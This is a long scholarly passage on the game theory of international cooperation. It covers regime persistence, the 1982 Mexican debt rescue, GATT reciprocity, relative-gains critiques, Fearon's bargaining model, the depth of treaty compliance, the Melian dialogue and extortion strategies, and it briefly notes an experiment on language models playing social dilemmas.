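He borrows a model of cooperation among firms from Oliver Williamson. A group can settle at a high or a low level of communication and cooperation, and either tends to persist. Moving from low to high takes much better conditions than staying high. Similarly, governments that have already built a regime keep the contacts, habits and information it gave them, and may keep the regime even when all of them would now prefer somewhat different rules. If building a regime took no effort, governments would not need one, because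 they could settle each problem as it arose.

Keohane's evidence is that governments did not rush to close their markets during the economic troubles of the 1970s and early 1980s. Industrial countries' exports fell in volume only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and grew faster than output in the other years. When the United States protected its manufacturers, it mostly negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporting countries, which avoided an open breach of the GATT and often left loopholes that let imports keep growing. The care governments took to get around the rules suggests that the rules constrained them to some degree. The export figures are weaker evidence, because firms that had come to depend on foreign markets would have lobbied to keep them open anyway. Keohane also concedes that both regimes weakened in the 1970s, and he argues that regimes decay after a long delay, not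 that they last forever.

### Making the future count for more

Axelrod and Keohane list four factors that lengthen the shadow of the future: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change their behavior. Regimes can do little to make leaders patient, but they can affect the other three.

Suppose State B again threatens permanent retaliation in the tariff game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. State A may be tempted to defect by one round with unusually high stakes, by a delay before B responds, or by a hidden subsidy that B may never notice. For each temptation separately, the table gives the limits within which A still does best to cooperate.

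| A's discount factor | Largest single round, compared with a normal one | Rounds A could cheat before B responds | Lowest chance that B notices a breach in any round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 1 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 4 times | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 times | 6 | 11% |

A patient state may therefore cooperate even when monitoring is slow and patchy, but an impatient one needs to expect that the other side will catch it quickly if it cheats. Lipson notes that governments improved monitoring in the GATT's Tokyo Round of the 1970s, which made trade barriers other than tariffs easier for foreign producers to see. He thinks economic bargains meet such conditions more often than military ones, because a state cheated on trade loses less and has time to respond. Under proposals to restrain AI, a breach may be hard to detect, and other states may be slow to respond to it.

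### Punishing the right party

Axelrod and Keohane argue that reciprocity among many players works only if the players can identify a defector, they can aim retaliation at it, and enough of them have a long-run reason to punish it.

Governments often lack enough incentive to punish a cheat. Suppose a state loses 2 points by punishing one, but this prevents later breaches that would have taken 1 point from each of twenty states, including itself. The group gains 20 points, but the state that acts ends up 1 point worse off, so each waits for another to do it. States can also direct punishment at a leader instead of a whole country. McGillivray and Smith (2000) observe that cooperation often restarts when a new leader takes office, as if the other states' quarrel had been with the old leader and not with the country.

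### Mexico's creditors in 1982

In August 1982, Mexico lacked the foreign currency to repay bank loans that were falling due. According to the official history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in this position, more than 500 banks had substantial loans to the Mexican government. If they had all demanded their money, Mexico would have defaulted and most of the banks would have lost heavily. But each bank would have done best by getting its own money back while the others kept lending. No creditor's government was going to make Mexico pay. Lipson's *The international organization of Third World debt* (1981) had found that banks relied on joint pressure from lenders and on the conditions attached to IMF loans.

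On 20 August, representatives of 115 banks met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, told them that Mexico would keep paying interest and asked them to postpone repayments of principal for 90 days. That morning, 14 of the largest creditors, from eight countries, had formed a committee to negotiate for all the banks. They had a recent model in the task force of 20 leading banks that, according to the IMF, had handled Poland's debts the year before.

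Besides the postponement, Mexico needed new loans to keep paying interest on the old ones. In December the banks agreed to lend another $5 billion. According to Lipson's *Bankers' Dilemmas* (1985), each creditor was to increase its outstanding loans by 7 percent.

A bank that had lent Mexico $10 million would owe $700,000 of this, or about 0.014 percent of the $5 billion. If it refused, the rescue would go ahead anyway and Mexico would keep paying interest on its old loan. A bank with $1 billion outstanding could not count on this, because a $70 million gap might make the deal fail. According to the IMF's history, the smaller banks knew it was in their interest to stay out as long as the large ones were prepared to lend more.

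The large banks had little trouble getting one another to cooperate. Lipson, who interviewed bankers and officials, explains that these banks dealt with each other daily, so each could respond to a favour or a refusal within days, and that they expected to stay in international lending for good. Small banks had no such ties abroad, but they had ties at home, and the creditor committees used these. A large American bank would press the smaller American banks it did business with, and central banks sometimes added pressure. The large banks thus replaced one game among 500 players with many two-player games, most of them repeated.

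The threshold formula shows why this could work. Say the small bank expects to lose a third of its new loan, so that refusing saves it about $233,000. Say also that its business with the larger bank brings in $50,000 a year, which it would lose by refusing. The bank then does better to lend if its discount factor is above 0.82. At 0.9, the lost business is worth $450,000, almost twice what it saves. (Apart from the 7 percent, these figures are invented.)

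The arrangement also met the other two conditions for retaliation, with some friction. The common percentage showed who had not paid, but banks from Japan, France and Switzerland disputed the sums on which it was based. Japanese banks said they had bought promissory notes from American banks and had not lent to Mexico. A large bank could pressure one holdout without harming the rest. The hardest cases were in the southwestern United States, where banks already had bad energy loans and had lent to Mexico mainly to support local trade. Regional banks passed messages to smaller banks but, according to Lipson, did not punish them.

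It worked, at least for the creditors. By March 1983, according to the IMF, more than 500 banks had signed. The new lending also gave banks time to set money aside against losses. By 1986, IMF figures show, banks in continental Europe held reserves averaging more than 20 percent of their loans to troubled developing countries. The debtors had less say. They sometimes asked for a permanent forum on debt, but creditors always refused, partly because they feared the debtors would control it.

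The case has an obvious weakness as evidence about states. The small banks had regulators above them and depended on the large banks for business, so the pressure on them came from above. The case shows that strong actors can organise many weak ones, but not that the small banks could have made a large bank keep its word.

### Itemised and general exchange

The banks matched contributions to a formula. In a 1986 article, Keohane called this kind of exchange specific reciprocity, in which named partners trade things of equal value in a set order. In diffuse reciprocity, a state contributes to a group without keeping exact accounts and expects the group as a whole to treat it fairly over time. Tit for tat is an example of specific reciprocity, and neighbours who help each other without keeping count practise the diffuse kind.

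Partners in an itemised exchange may disagree about what counts as an equal return, and then each sees the other's response as a new offence. A state that relies on diffuse reciprocity risks giving more than it gets back.

The GATT combined specific and diffuse reciprocity through most-favoured-nation treatment, the rule that a country must offer every member the best terms it gives to any of them. Suppose Country A cuts its steel tariff from 10 to 5 percent after Country B agrees to cut its tariff on machinery, which is specific reciprocity. Under the rule, A must also charge 5 percent on steel from Country C, another member, although C gave nothing. The reciprocity between A and C is diffuse because C is expected to make concessions of its own in other talks.

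C could take the lower tariff and offer nothing. GATT negotiators limited this by bargaining over each product mainly with its principal supplier. If B supplies 80 percent of A's imported steel, only a fifth of the benefit goes to countries that offered nothing in return. A stricter remedy is conditional most-favoured-nation treatment, under which C gets the lower tariff only if it offers something equivalent. The United States followed that practice until 1923, but had to negotiate anew with every country that asked. Some Tokyo Round agreements partly returned to it. For example, members that did not sign the code on government purchasing had no right to its benefits.

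Equal treatment also makes it harder to retaliate against a single country, because a tariff raised under the rule applies to every supplier. The GATT therefore allowed members to authorise an injured country to withdraw concessions from the offender alone.

### Did the trade regime change conduct?

If Keohane is right, members of the GATT and the WTO should have traded more with each other than similar countries outside them did. In 2004, the economist Andrew Rose tested this with about fifty years of data on 175 countries. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a shared language. He checked whether pairs of members traded more than the model predicted. In his main estimate, members traded about 4 percent less with each other than pairs of outsiders did, a difference too small to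 distinguish from zero.

Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei replied in 2007 that Rose had averaged over members that behaved very differently. Many developing countries had joined without cutting their tariffs much, and rich countries had kept some sectors, such as farming, largely out of the negotiations. Allowing for these differences, they estimated that the regime had raised world trade by about 120 percent. The increase was large for industrial countries, which had bargained reciprocally, and absent in the sectors that had not opened. Two partners also traded more when both had liberalised than when only one had. This pattern fits reciprocity better than the idea that membership changes conduct by itself.

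But governments choose whether to join and which sectors to open. A country with strong exporters is more likely to do both, and its trade might have grown without any treaty. The same problem arises in research on an IMF rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current trade. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the rule went on to comply. In 2005 Jana von Stein allowed for unobserved differences between governments that signed and those that did not, and found that the commitment had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins reanalysed the data by matching similar countries and found an effect again. The estimated effect therefore depends a good deal on how researchers model the decision to join. Realists claim more broadly that states mostly sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway.

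### Contracts and mediators

Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the rules themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. When the models played a game once, with no added rules, they consistently defected. The experimenters then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, new partners whose records a player could see, a mediator that players could let decide for them, or a contract that attached payments to particular moves.

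In theory, any of the four mechanisms can sustain cooperation between selfish players. In the experiments, contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models faced a variety of partners. Cooperation under the mechanisms rose when the experimenters simulated a population in which the more successful models spread.

These results partly support Keohane, since changing the rules changed what self-interested players did. But the software carried out every contract and the mediator always did what it had announced, whereas a government can withdraw from either kind of arrangement. The mechanism closest to his regimes only gave players information about each other's past conduct, and it was less effective than the two that bound them.

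## The realist case against counting on reciprocity

Repeated dealings and institutions both guard against cheating. Realists think states have other reasons to refuse a bargain, above all the worry that a rival will gain more from it. Other critics, using the same game theory as Axelrod, point out that states must agree on terms before anyone can cheat on them. They also point out that states may keep most of their treaties only because the treaties require so little.

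### Gains that a rival could use

Keohane treats anarchy mainly as the lack of anyone to enforce promises. For realists it also means that nobody protects a state from attack, so a government has to consider what its partner might later do with the gains from cooperation. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had overlooked this. In his view, a state will turn down or leave an arrangement that benefits it greatly if it expects its partners to gain more. In 1994, John Mearsheimer made a similar case against relying on international institutions, and added that the same concern applies to trade, because a richer state can buy a stronger army.

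Suppose State A has its usual payoffs in the tariff game, but State B gains more from open trade. B's payoffs are 8, 6, 1 and 0 in the order T, R, P, S, so both states are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose also that A subtracts a share of B's points from its own because it fears what B may do with them.

| Outcome | A's points | B's points | Value to A if it subtracts a quarter of B's points | Value to A if it subtracts half |
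| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A has high tariffs | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both have low tariffs | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both have high tariffs | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Only B has high tariffs | 0 | 8 | −2 | −4 |

If A subtracts a quarter of B's payoff from its own, it still prefers open trade to a tariff war, but by less than before. The minimum discount factor at which the threat of permanent retaliation deters A from cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If A subtracts half, it prefers the tariff war. A is then in Deadlock, and B cannot persuade it to cooperate by promising to cooperate for as long as A does.

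The result depends on how unequal the gains are. If open trade gave each state 3 points, A would prefer it to a tariff war unless A subtracted all of B's points. B can also make an unequal deal acceptable by sharing its profits. If B gives A 1.5 points each round, both get 4.5. If A subtracts half of B's points, it values this deal at 2.25, well above the 0.5 it gets from a tariff war. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that relative gains can block a deal only if the parties cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power between them. He complains that those who stress relative gains have not explained when that would happen.

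Duncan Snidal replied to the realists in 1991 that the concern about relative gains fades as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that moving from a tariff war to open trade gives A 2 points and B 5. If B is A's only rival and A subtracts half of B's gain, A ends up 0.5 worse off. If A instead has ten rivals that it fears equally and subtracts half of their average gain, B's 5 points lower A's score by only 0.25, leaving A 1.75 better off. Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, and that they may affect who cooperates with whom when a few large states matter most. His reply is therefore much stronger for trade among dozens of countries than for relations between two superpowers.

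Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why a state would care about its rival's gains. The states in his model want only to do well themselves, but they can attack one another. Suppose states A and B each hold half of something worth 20 points, and B has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. A trade deal that gives B the larger gain raises that chance to 60 percent. War is now worth 12 points to B, minus the damage it would suffer from fighting, while peace is worth 10. If the damage would exceed 2 points, B stays at peace and A can safely accept the smaller gain. If it would be less, A has good reason to refuse the deal. On this account, relative gains matter when war does so little damage that a state would benefit from using its gains against the partner that helped it make them.

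In the trade disputes that realists cite, Fearon finds little evidence that governments feared a partner would turn its gains into military threats or economic extortion. Grieco studied talks between the United States and the European Community on trade barriers other than tariffs, and Michael Mastanduno studied American dealings with Japan. Both studies showed governments bargaining hard for the larger share, but Mastanduno wrote that the immediate concern was economic well-being. A government that wants more of the profits can behave in the same way as one that fears its partner's growth.

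Where the fear is justified, though, tit for tat helps little, because B cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its new strength, and the deal may have weakened A's ability to retaliate.

### Holding out for better terms

The tariff game has only one way to cooperate, but a real trade agreement could take many forms, and governments disagree about which to sign. Fearon argues that in almost every attempt at cooperation, states therefore first bargain over terms and then face the problem of enforcing them. He models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way, and the enforcement as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with permanent retaliation.

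Suppose two states can sign a trade deal with or without a concession by State B on one product. Both prefer either version to no deal, but State A wants the concession and B does not want to make it. In one of Fearon's examples, each state gets 1 point a year under its preferred version, gets 0 under the other, and loses 5 for each year without a deal. Compared with having no deal, each state therefore gains 6 points a year under its preferred version and 5 under the other, a difference of 20 percent.

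If a state discounts the future by 10 percent a year, an extra point every year from now on is worth about 10 points today. It loses about 0.42 points for each month without a deal. It will therefore keep waiting if the chance that the other side will give way in the next month is more than about 4.2 percent, and give way at once if the chance is lower. The standoff can continue only when each side expects the other to give way at exactly this rate.

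If both governments become more patient and discount the future by only 2 percent a year, the extra point a year is worth 50 points today. Waiting is then worthwhile even if the monthly chance that the other side gives way is only 0.8 percent, so both sides can hold out for much longer, as the table shows.

| Yearly discounting of the future | Value today of winning the better terms | Average wait for a deal | Chance of a deal within a year |
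| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | 5 points | 6 months | 86% |
| 10 percent | 10 points | 1 year | 63% |
| 5 percent | 20 points | 2 years | 39% |
| 2 percent | 50 points | 5 years | 18% |

A long shadow of the future therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it slower to reach. These figures describe the least efficient equilibrium of the model. In other equilibria, one side may give way at the start, and the average wait is shorter. Fearon gets a similar result when neither side knows how much the other suffers without a deal. A state then holds out partly to show that it can bear the delay, and the more patient both sides are, the longer they must hold out to show this.

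The model also explains why negotiators seem to worry so little about cheating. If governments expect that any version of a deal would be broken, they have no reason to argue seriously over its terms, so scholars mostly study talks in which enforcement already looked feasible. These talks are therefore not evidence that enforcement is unimportant.

Trade talks fit the bargaining part of the argument. In the GATT's Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. In the later Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The evidence that patience itself causes delay is weaker. Fearon compares border disputes, where a settlement would last a very long time and the parties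 often hold out for decades, with joint intervention in currency markets, which is brief and which central banks arrange quickly. Russia and Japan have lost trade and investment because of their dispute over the Kuril Islands. But territorial disputes differ from currency intervention in many ways besides how long an agreement lasts, and Fearon concedes that he could not measure leaders' discount rates directly.

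His assumption that only two deals are possible is also restrictive, as he acknowledges. If the states can compromise between the two, and each knows what the other would accept, standard bargaining models predict an immediate agreement however patient they are. When each side has private information, some models predict long delays and others almost none. The objection is therefore strongest when the disputed item is hard to divide, or when a government has to rebuild a coalition at home before it can make a new offer.

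In talks among many states, the threat of exclusion can also discourage delay. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free trade area of their own. A state that risks exclusion has less to gain by waiting, as long as the others can do without it.

### Treaties that change little

States comply with most of their treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, among others, concluded that punishment has little to do with this. They traced most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changes that no government controls, and recommended consultation and technical help instead of sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that this evidence suffers from a selection problem, because states may be choosing treaties that are easy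 to keep. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have chosen easier music.

For treaties, the equivalent of musical difficulty is the depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States will keep a treaty with no depth even if nobody threatens them, as in Harmony.

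Deeper tariff cuts are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and have a discount factor of 0.95. Near that starting point, doubling the agreed cut roughly doubles the value of the treaty but quadruples what a state gains by cheating for one round. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Both states would gain from abolishing their tariffs, but they could not make an agreement to do so hold.

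Some of their best evidence comes from arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the number already built or under construction. SALT II, in 1979, would have let both sides increase their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what they were planning anyway. Downs and colleagues also cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who found that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, required emissions cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

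Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements come with stronger enforcement. When governments cut trade barriers further in the Uruguay Round, they also removed a losing country's power to veto retaliation. Rules against oil pollution from tankers also gained stronger enforcement. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge, but ships discharged between 3 and more than 30 times the legal amount. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, and port states could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied. The threat of detention may not be the only reason, because an inspector can also see a tank in port much more easily than a discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues accept that openness to inspection was critical, but argue that it would not have been enough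 without the threat of detention.

The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues are the agreements of the late Cold War, such as the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and had no provision for punishment. They discount these agreements because the Soviet political system was changing so much that the country's earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is reasonable for agreements from the Soviet Union's last months, but less so for the missile treaty, signed in 1987. Fearon adds that if states were losing large benefits because of poor enforcement, their leaders should be complaining about it and looking for remedies. In his view, Downs and colleagues do not show that American and Soviet leaders thought they were losing such benefits.

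Flexible terms can also make agreements deeper. Governments are most tempted to break a trade treaty at times such as a recession, when threatened industries will pay most for protection. In the tariff game, with a discount factor of 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 18 points more to a state than permanent retaliation. Suppose that protecting an industry is worth an extra 20 points in one bad year. The government would then raise its tariffs even if permanent retaliation followed. An escape clause would let it raise them for that year only, after which both sides would go back to cooperating and each would keep the 18 points. The GATT had such a clause for import surges that injured a domestic industry.

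Downs and colleagues themselves suggest that governments set penalties high enough to prevent constant defection but low enough to permit it when domestic pressure peaks. This helps when temptation is temporary, provided that other states can verify the emergency or penalize the use of the exception. It does not help when temptation is strong every year, which is the problem their model describes.

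### Tournament players and states

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments played for the same payoffs and survived every defeat, so tit for tat could lose narrowly to JOSS and make up the points against other programs. A state with one great rival has no other opponents against whom to recover its losses, and if an attack destroys it, it has no later chance to reciprocate.

Gowa (1986), in *Anarchy, Egoism, and Third Images*, a review of Axelrod's book, questioned how far his results apply to world politics. She criticized his model for leaving out dominant states. She noted that the importance of this omission depends on how common such states are, and thought that American power still explained a good deal about economic relations among the Western industrial countries. She also suggested that the conflict between states may be more severe than Axelrod's payoffs imply, and that a government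 may be responding more to pressure at home than to its rival's actions.

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared what a state in an arms race can achieve by acting alone, by tacit bargaining and by formal negotiation, depending on what each side wants and how well it can read the other. As Gowa reports, they observed that when domestic demand for weapons is strong enough, the two sides may be playing Deadlock rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did not establish how common this is, and they drew their examples from races that did not end in war.

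They also found that a purely defensive step can lead a rival to buy either more or fewer weapons. If new defences make each of the rival's weapons 10 percent less effective, it may buy fewer because each achieves less, or more because it needs more to reach the same goal.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, examined talks that failed even though the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May 1955. Declassified American papers suggest that the talks failed because Washington did not want an agreement at the time, rather than because of mistrust or the lack of a good strategy for building trust. Evangelista therefore concluded that the game was Deadlock.

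Fearon reads the same episode as a standoff rather than Deadlock. He quotes a memorandum of June 1955 in which the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon infers that the government found the arms race costly and expected better terms if it waited. On this reading, Washington preferred the race only to the treaty then on offer, whereas in Deadlock it would have preferred the race to any treaty it could realistically get.

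The two readings predict the same behaviour in 1955 but differ about what could happen later. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972. Each could check the test ban without inspectors on the other's territory, and by 1972 reconnaissance satellites let each count the other's launchers. This fits Fearon's account better than a lasting Deadlock, although American preferences may also have changed since 1955.

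Some of these criticisms don't undermine the theory of repeated games, because it never depended on the tournaments. The formula for the minimum discount factor applies to a single pair of states, even an unequal one, so inequality changes how much deterrence a bargain needs. Domestic pressure for arms is a harder objection to answer, because it can leave the two sides in Deadlock.

### What the critics accept

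Much of this criticism relies on the theory it is meant to correct. In Fearon's model, governments haggle because they expect retaliation to enforce the eventual deal. In Powell's, states can accept unequal gains when war is expensive, and they can then cooperate as Axelrod described.

Downs and colleagues want more retaliation, and they suspect that the most effective kind will often come from individual states acting without perfect coordination. They also suggest that a group might admit only states that will seldom need to break its rules, so that the members can set a higher standard and enforce it. Such a group would resemble Axelrod's small clusters of cooperators, though Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must choose between deep cooperation and wide membership.

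Realists differ from advocates of tit for tat over the size of the response. They argue that matching the offence may be fair but won't necessarily deter, because retaliation works only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained. A small country that answers a large one's tariff with an equal tariff may inflict a much smaller loss than that.

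## The case that reciprocity needs rough equality

The claim that a weak party cannot hold a strong one to its word is much older than game theory. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. Before attacking, the Athenian commanders sent envoys to demand that the island submit and pay tribute. The Athenian historian Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue, much of which he probably composed himself. In Fordham University's online translation, the envoys refuse to discuss justice because "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power".

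The Melians therefore appealed to Athens's interests. They warned that Athens might fall one day and need mercy, that other neutral states would expect to be next, and that Sparta would defend Melos because Spartans had settled it. The Athenian envoys replied that the mainland neutrals felt too safe to act, and that Sparta would not send an army across a sea that Athens controlled. They also thought their own subjects would see Melos's neutrality as a sign of Athenian weakness. Keohane expects concern for reputation to keep states to their word, but here it gave Athens a reason to be harsh.

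Melos refused to submit and surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island themselves. When Athens lost the war in 404 BC, its people feared the same fate, according to the historian Xenophon, but Sparta spared them. The Athenian envoys had more or less predicted this when they said that a defeated Athens would have less to fear from Sparta than from its own rebellious subjects.

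### Hobbes and Hume

Hobbes explained why most people are not in Athens's position. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are nearly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. He thought this equality made people quarrel, since each could hope to get what another had. But it also gives everyone a reason to want peace, because nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. In a later chapter, with God in mind, he wrote that if any man had possessed "power irresistible", there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit.

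States fit this argument less well than people do. A strong man has to sleep, but a great power can keep watch at all times, and a small country usually has no way to destroy it except by Hobbes's other method, an alliance. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but he thought war between kings did not bring the misery of war between individuals, because the kings' subjects could still work in safety behind the frontier forts.

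David Hume made this case most plainly in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice in the strict sense, and they would have no property rights against us. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them, and a strong party gains nothing from a rule that protects someone who cannot resist.

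Hume's condition is very demanding because it covers only creatures incapable of any resistance. His clear example is animals. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples he called Indians had "tempted us to imagine" ourselves in the same position toward them, which suggests he thought they were wrong. He added that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance by persuasion and charm. Hume also thought justice spreads from one society to another as they find their dealings useful, so a weak party might get fair treatment by being useful even if it is not dangerous.

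### The side that loses least

In the tariff game, the effect of a partner's resentment is that a state that cheats loses R − P in every round after the partner retaliates. Under permanent retaliation, the minimum discount factor is (T − R)/(T − P), which depends on this loss and on the one-time gain from cheating, T − R. When the two states' payoffs differ, the bargain holds only if each state meets its own minimum.

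Suppose State A is a large economy with many other markets, so a tariff war with State B does it little harm. B's payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and A's are the same except for a higher P. The last column gives the total A gets by cheating and then keeping its tariffs high, at a discount factor of 0.9. Steady cooperation is worth 30 to A in every row.

| A's payoff in a tariff war (P) | A's loss in each round of retaliation | A's minimum discount factor | Value to A of cheating |
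| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 30.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 32 |

B needs a discount factor of only 0.5 in every row, but its patience does not help, because A is the one with a reason to cheat. The state that loses least from a breakdown therefore determines how much the future has to count. If A's government values a gain next year at 95 percent of the same gain today, then when P is 1 it will cooperate even if it sees a 47 percent chance that the relationship will end within a year. When P is 2.8, it will cooperate only if that chance is no more than about 4 percent. When P is 3, A would have to value the future as much as the present, which it cannot do if there is any chance that the relationship will end. Above 3, A prefers the tariff war to mutual cooperation and is in Deadlock.

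Under tit for tat, moderate inequality does not change what it takes to deter A. The threshold of 0.67 does not depend on P, so it stays the same if A's P rises from 1 to 2.

Size alone does not matter either. Suppose a trade deal is worth a thousand times less to A than to B, relative to their economies. A's gain from cheating and its loss from retaliation are both a thousand times smaller than B's, so the minimum discount factor at which A will cooperate is still 0.5. Inequality undermines reciprocity only if it makes the strong state's loss from retaliation small compared with its gain from cheating.

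B cannot make up for this by retaliating harder in the same game, because P is already the lowest payoff B can hold A to. B would have to hurt A in some other area or find allies.

Inequality can also make the weaker side less willing to retaliate. Suppose B depends so heavily on A's fuel that a tariff war would ruin it, and it gets 0 points from mutual defection but 1 from opening its market alone. B is then in Chicken while A is still in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If A keeps its tariffs high, B does better in that round to leave its own market open, and A gets 5 points instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Kim's *Reciprocity in Asymmetry* (2005) similarly concludes that a state which expects no cooperation and regards mutual defection as the worst outcome will probably cooperate alone. It recommends reciprocity between unequal states if both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual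 defection, and mutual defection to cooperating alone. A strong state that gets more than 3 points from mutual defection does not meet the first condition, and B in this example does not meet the second.

A strong state that has not reached Deadlock may still cooperate if it gets better terms. If A's P is 2.8 and both states have a discount factor of 0.9, equal terms fail, because cheating is worth 30.2 to A and cooperation only 30. But the lopsided bargain from the folk theorem, in which B always keeps its tariffs low and A does so only every other round, is worth at least 39.5 to A. It is worth at least 14.2 to B, compared with 10 from a permanent tariff war. Neither state gains by departing from this bargain, so it holds. As inequality grows, states may therefore cooperate on unfair terms before they stop cooperating.

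### When the strong side gives more than it gets

Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, studied unequal power in a simpler game. Each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, or defect and pay nothing. The paper defines power as the size of the benefit a player can give. The strong player gives (1 + a)b and the weak player (1 − a)b, where a, between 0 and 1, measures the inequality. Both pay the same cost, and two cooperators produce a total benefit of 2b however unequal they are.

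The strong player receives only what the weak one can give. Its payoffs are T = (1 − a)b, R = (1 − a)b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) then gives the condition that Colnaghi and colleagues derive:

w > c/((1 − a)b).

The discount factor, w, is the chance that the two players will meet again. The second threshold for tit for tat, (T − R)/(R − S), equals the first in this game. The weak player's condition is the same as the strong player's, with 1 + a in place of 1 − a. The table uses b = 1 and c = 0.4, as Colnaghi and colleagues do in most of their examples.

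| Inequality (a) | Strong player's gain from a round of cooperation | Weak player's gain | Chance of meeting again that the strong player needs | Chance that the weak player needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | None is high enough | 0.25 |

At a = 0.6, the strong player gives up 0.4 by cooperating and gains 0.4 from its partner's cooperation, so cooperating isn't worthwhile however likely the players are to meet again. Above 0.6, the strong player is in Deadlock, where it does better if both defect than if both cooperate. It defects because its partner has too little to offer, and the model does not assume that power makes players greedier.

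Colnaghi and colleagues then let power vary, so that each player was as likely to be strong as weak in any encounter, and tested whether players gain by treating weaker partners differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they seldom did, and the best rule was almost always to play tit for tat with everyone or to defect against everyone. In a version of Chicken, however, players did well when the chance of meeting again was low or moderate if they played tit for tat with equals and stronger partners and always defected against weaker ones. In both games, average cooperation fell as inequality grew.

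The laboratory studies that Colnaghi and colleagues review mostly fit the model. People cooperate less in Prisoner's Dilemmas when the payoffs are unequal, and the players who gain least from cooperation are the most tempted to defect. Players who gain more are more willing to start cooperating and less likely to retaliate when the other player defects. In a 1974 study by M. B. Talley, showing players the payoffs reduced cooperation when the payoffs were unequal and increased it when they were equal.

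The model allows its players only tit for tat or constant defection, so the strong player cannot hold out for better terms and the weak player cannot offer it compensation to keep cooperating. This makes cooperation look more fragile than it would be between governments that can negotiate.

### Extortion

A strong player can also impose better terms without negotiating. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that either player in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores by following a rule based only on the last round. An extortioner uses such a rule to keep its own gain above P, the payoff when both players defect, at a chosen multiple of the other player's.

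The table gives one rule that works with the tariff payoffs and a multiple of 3.

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

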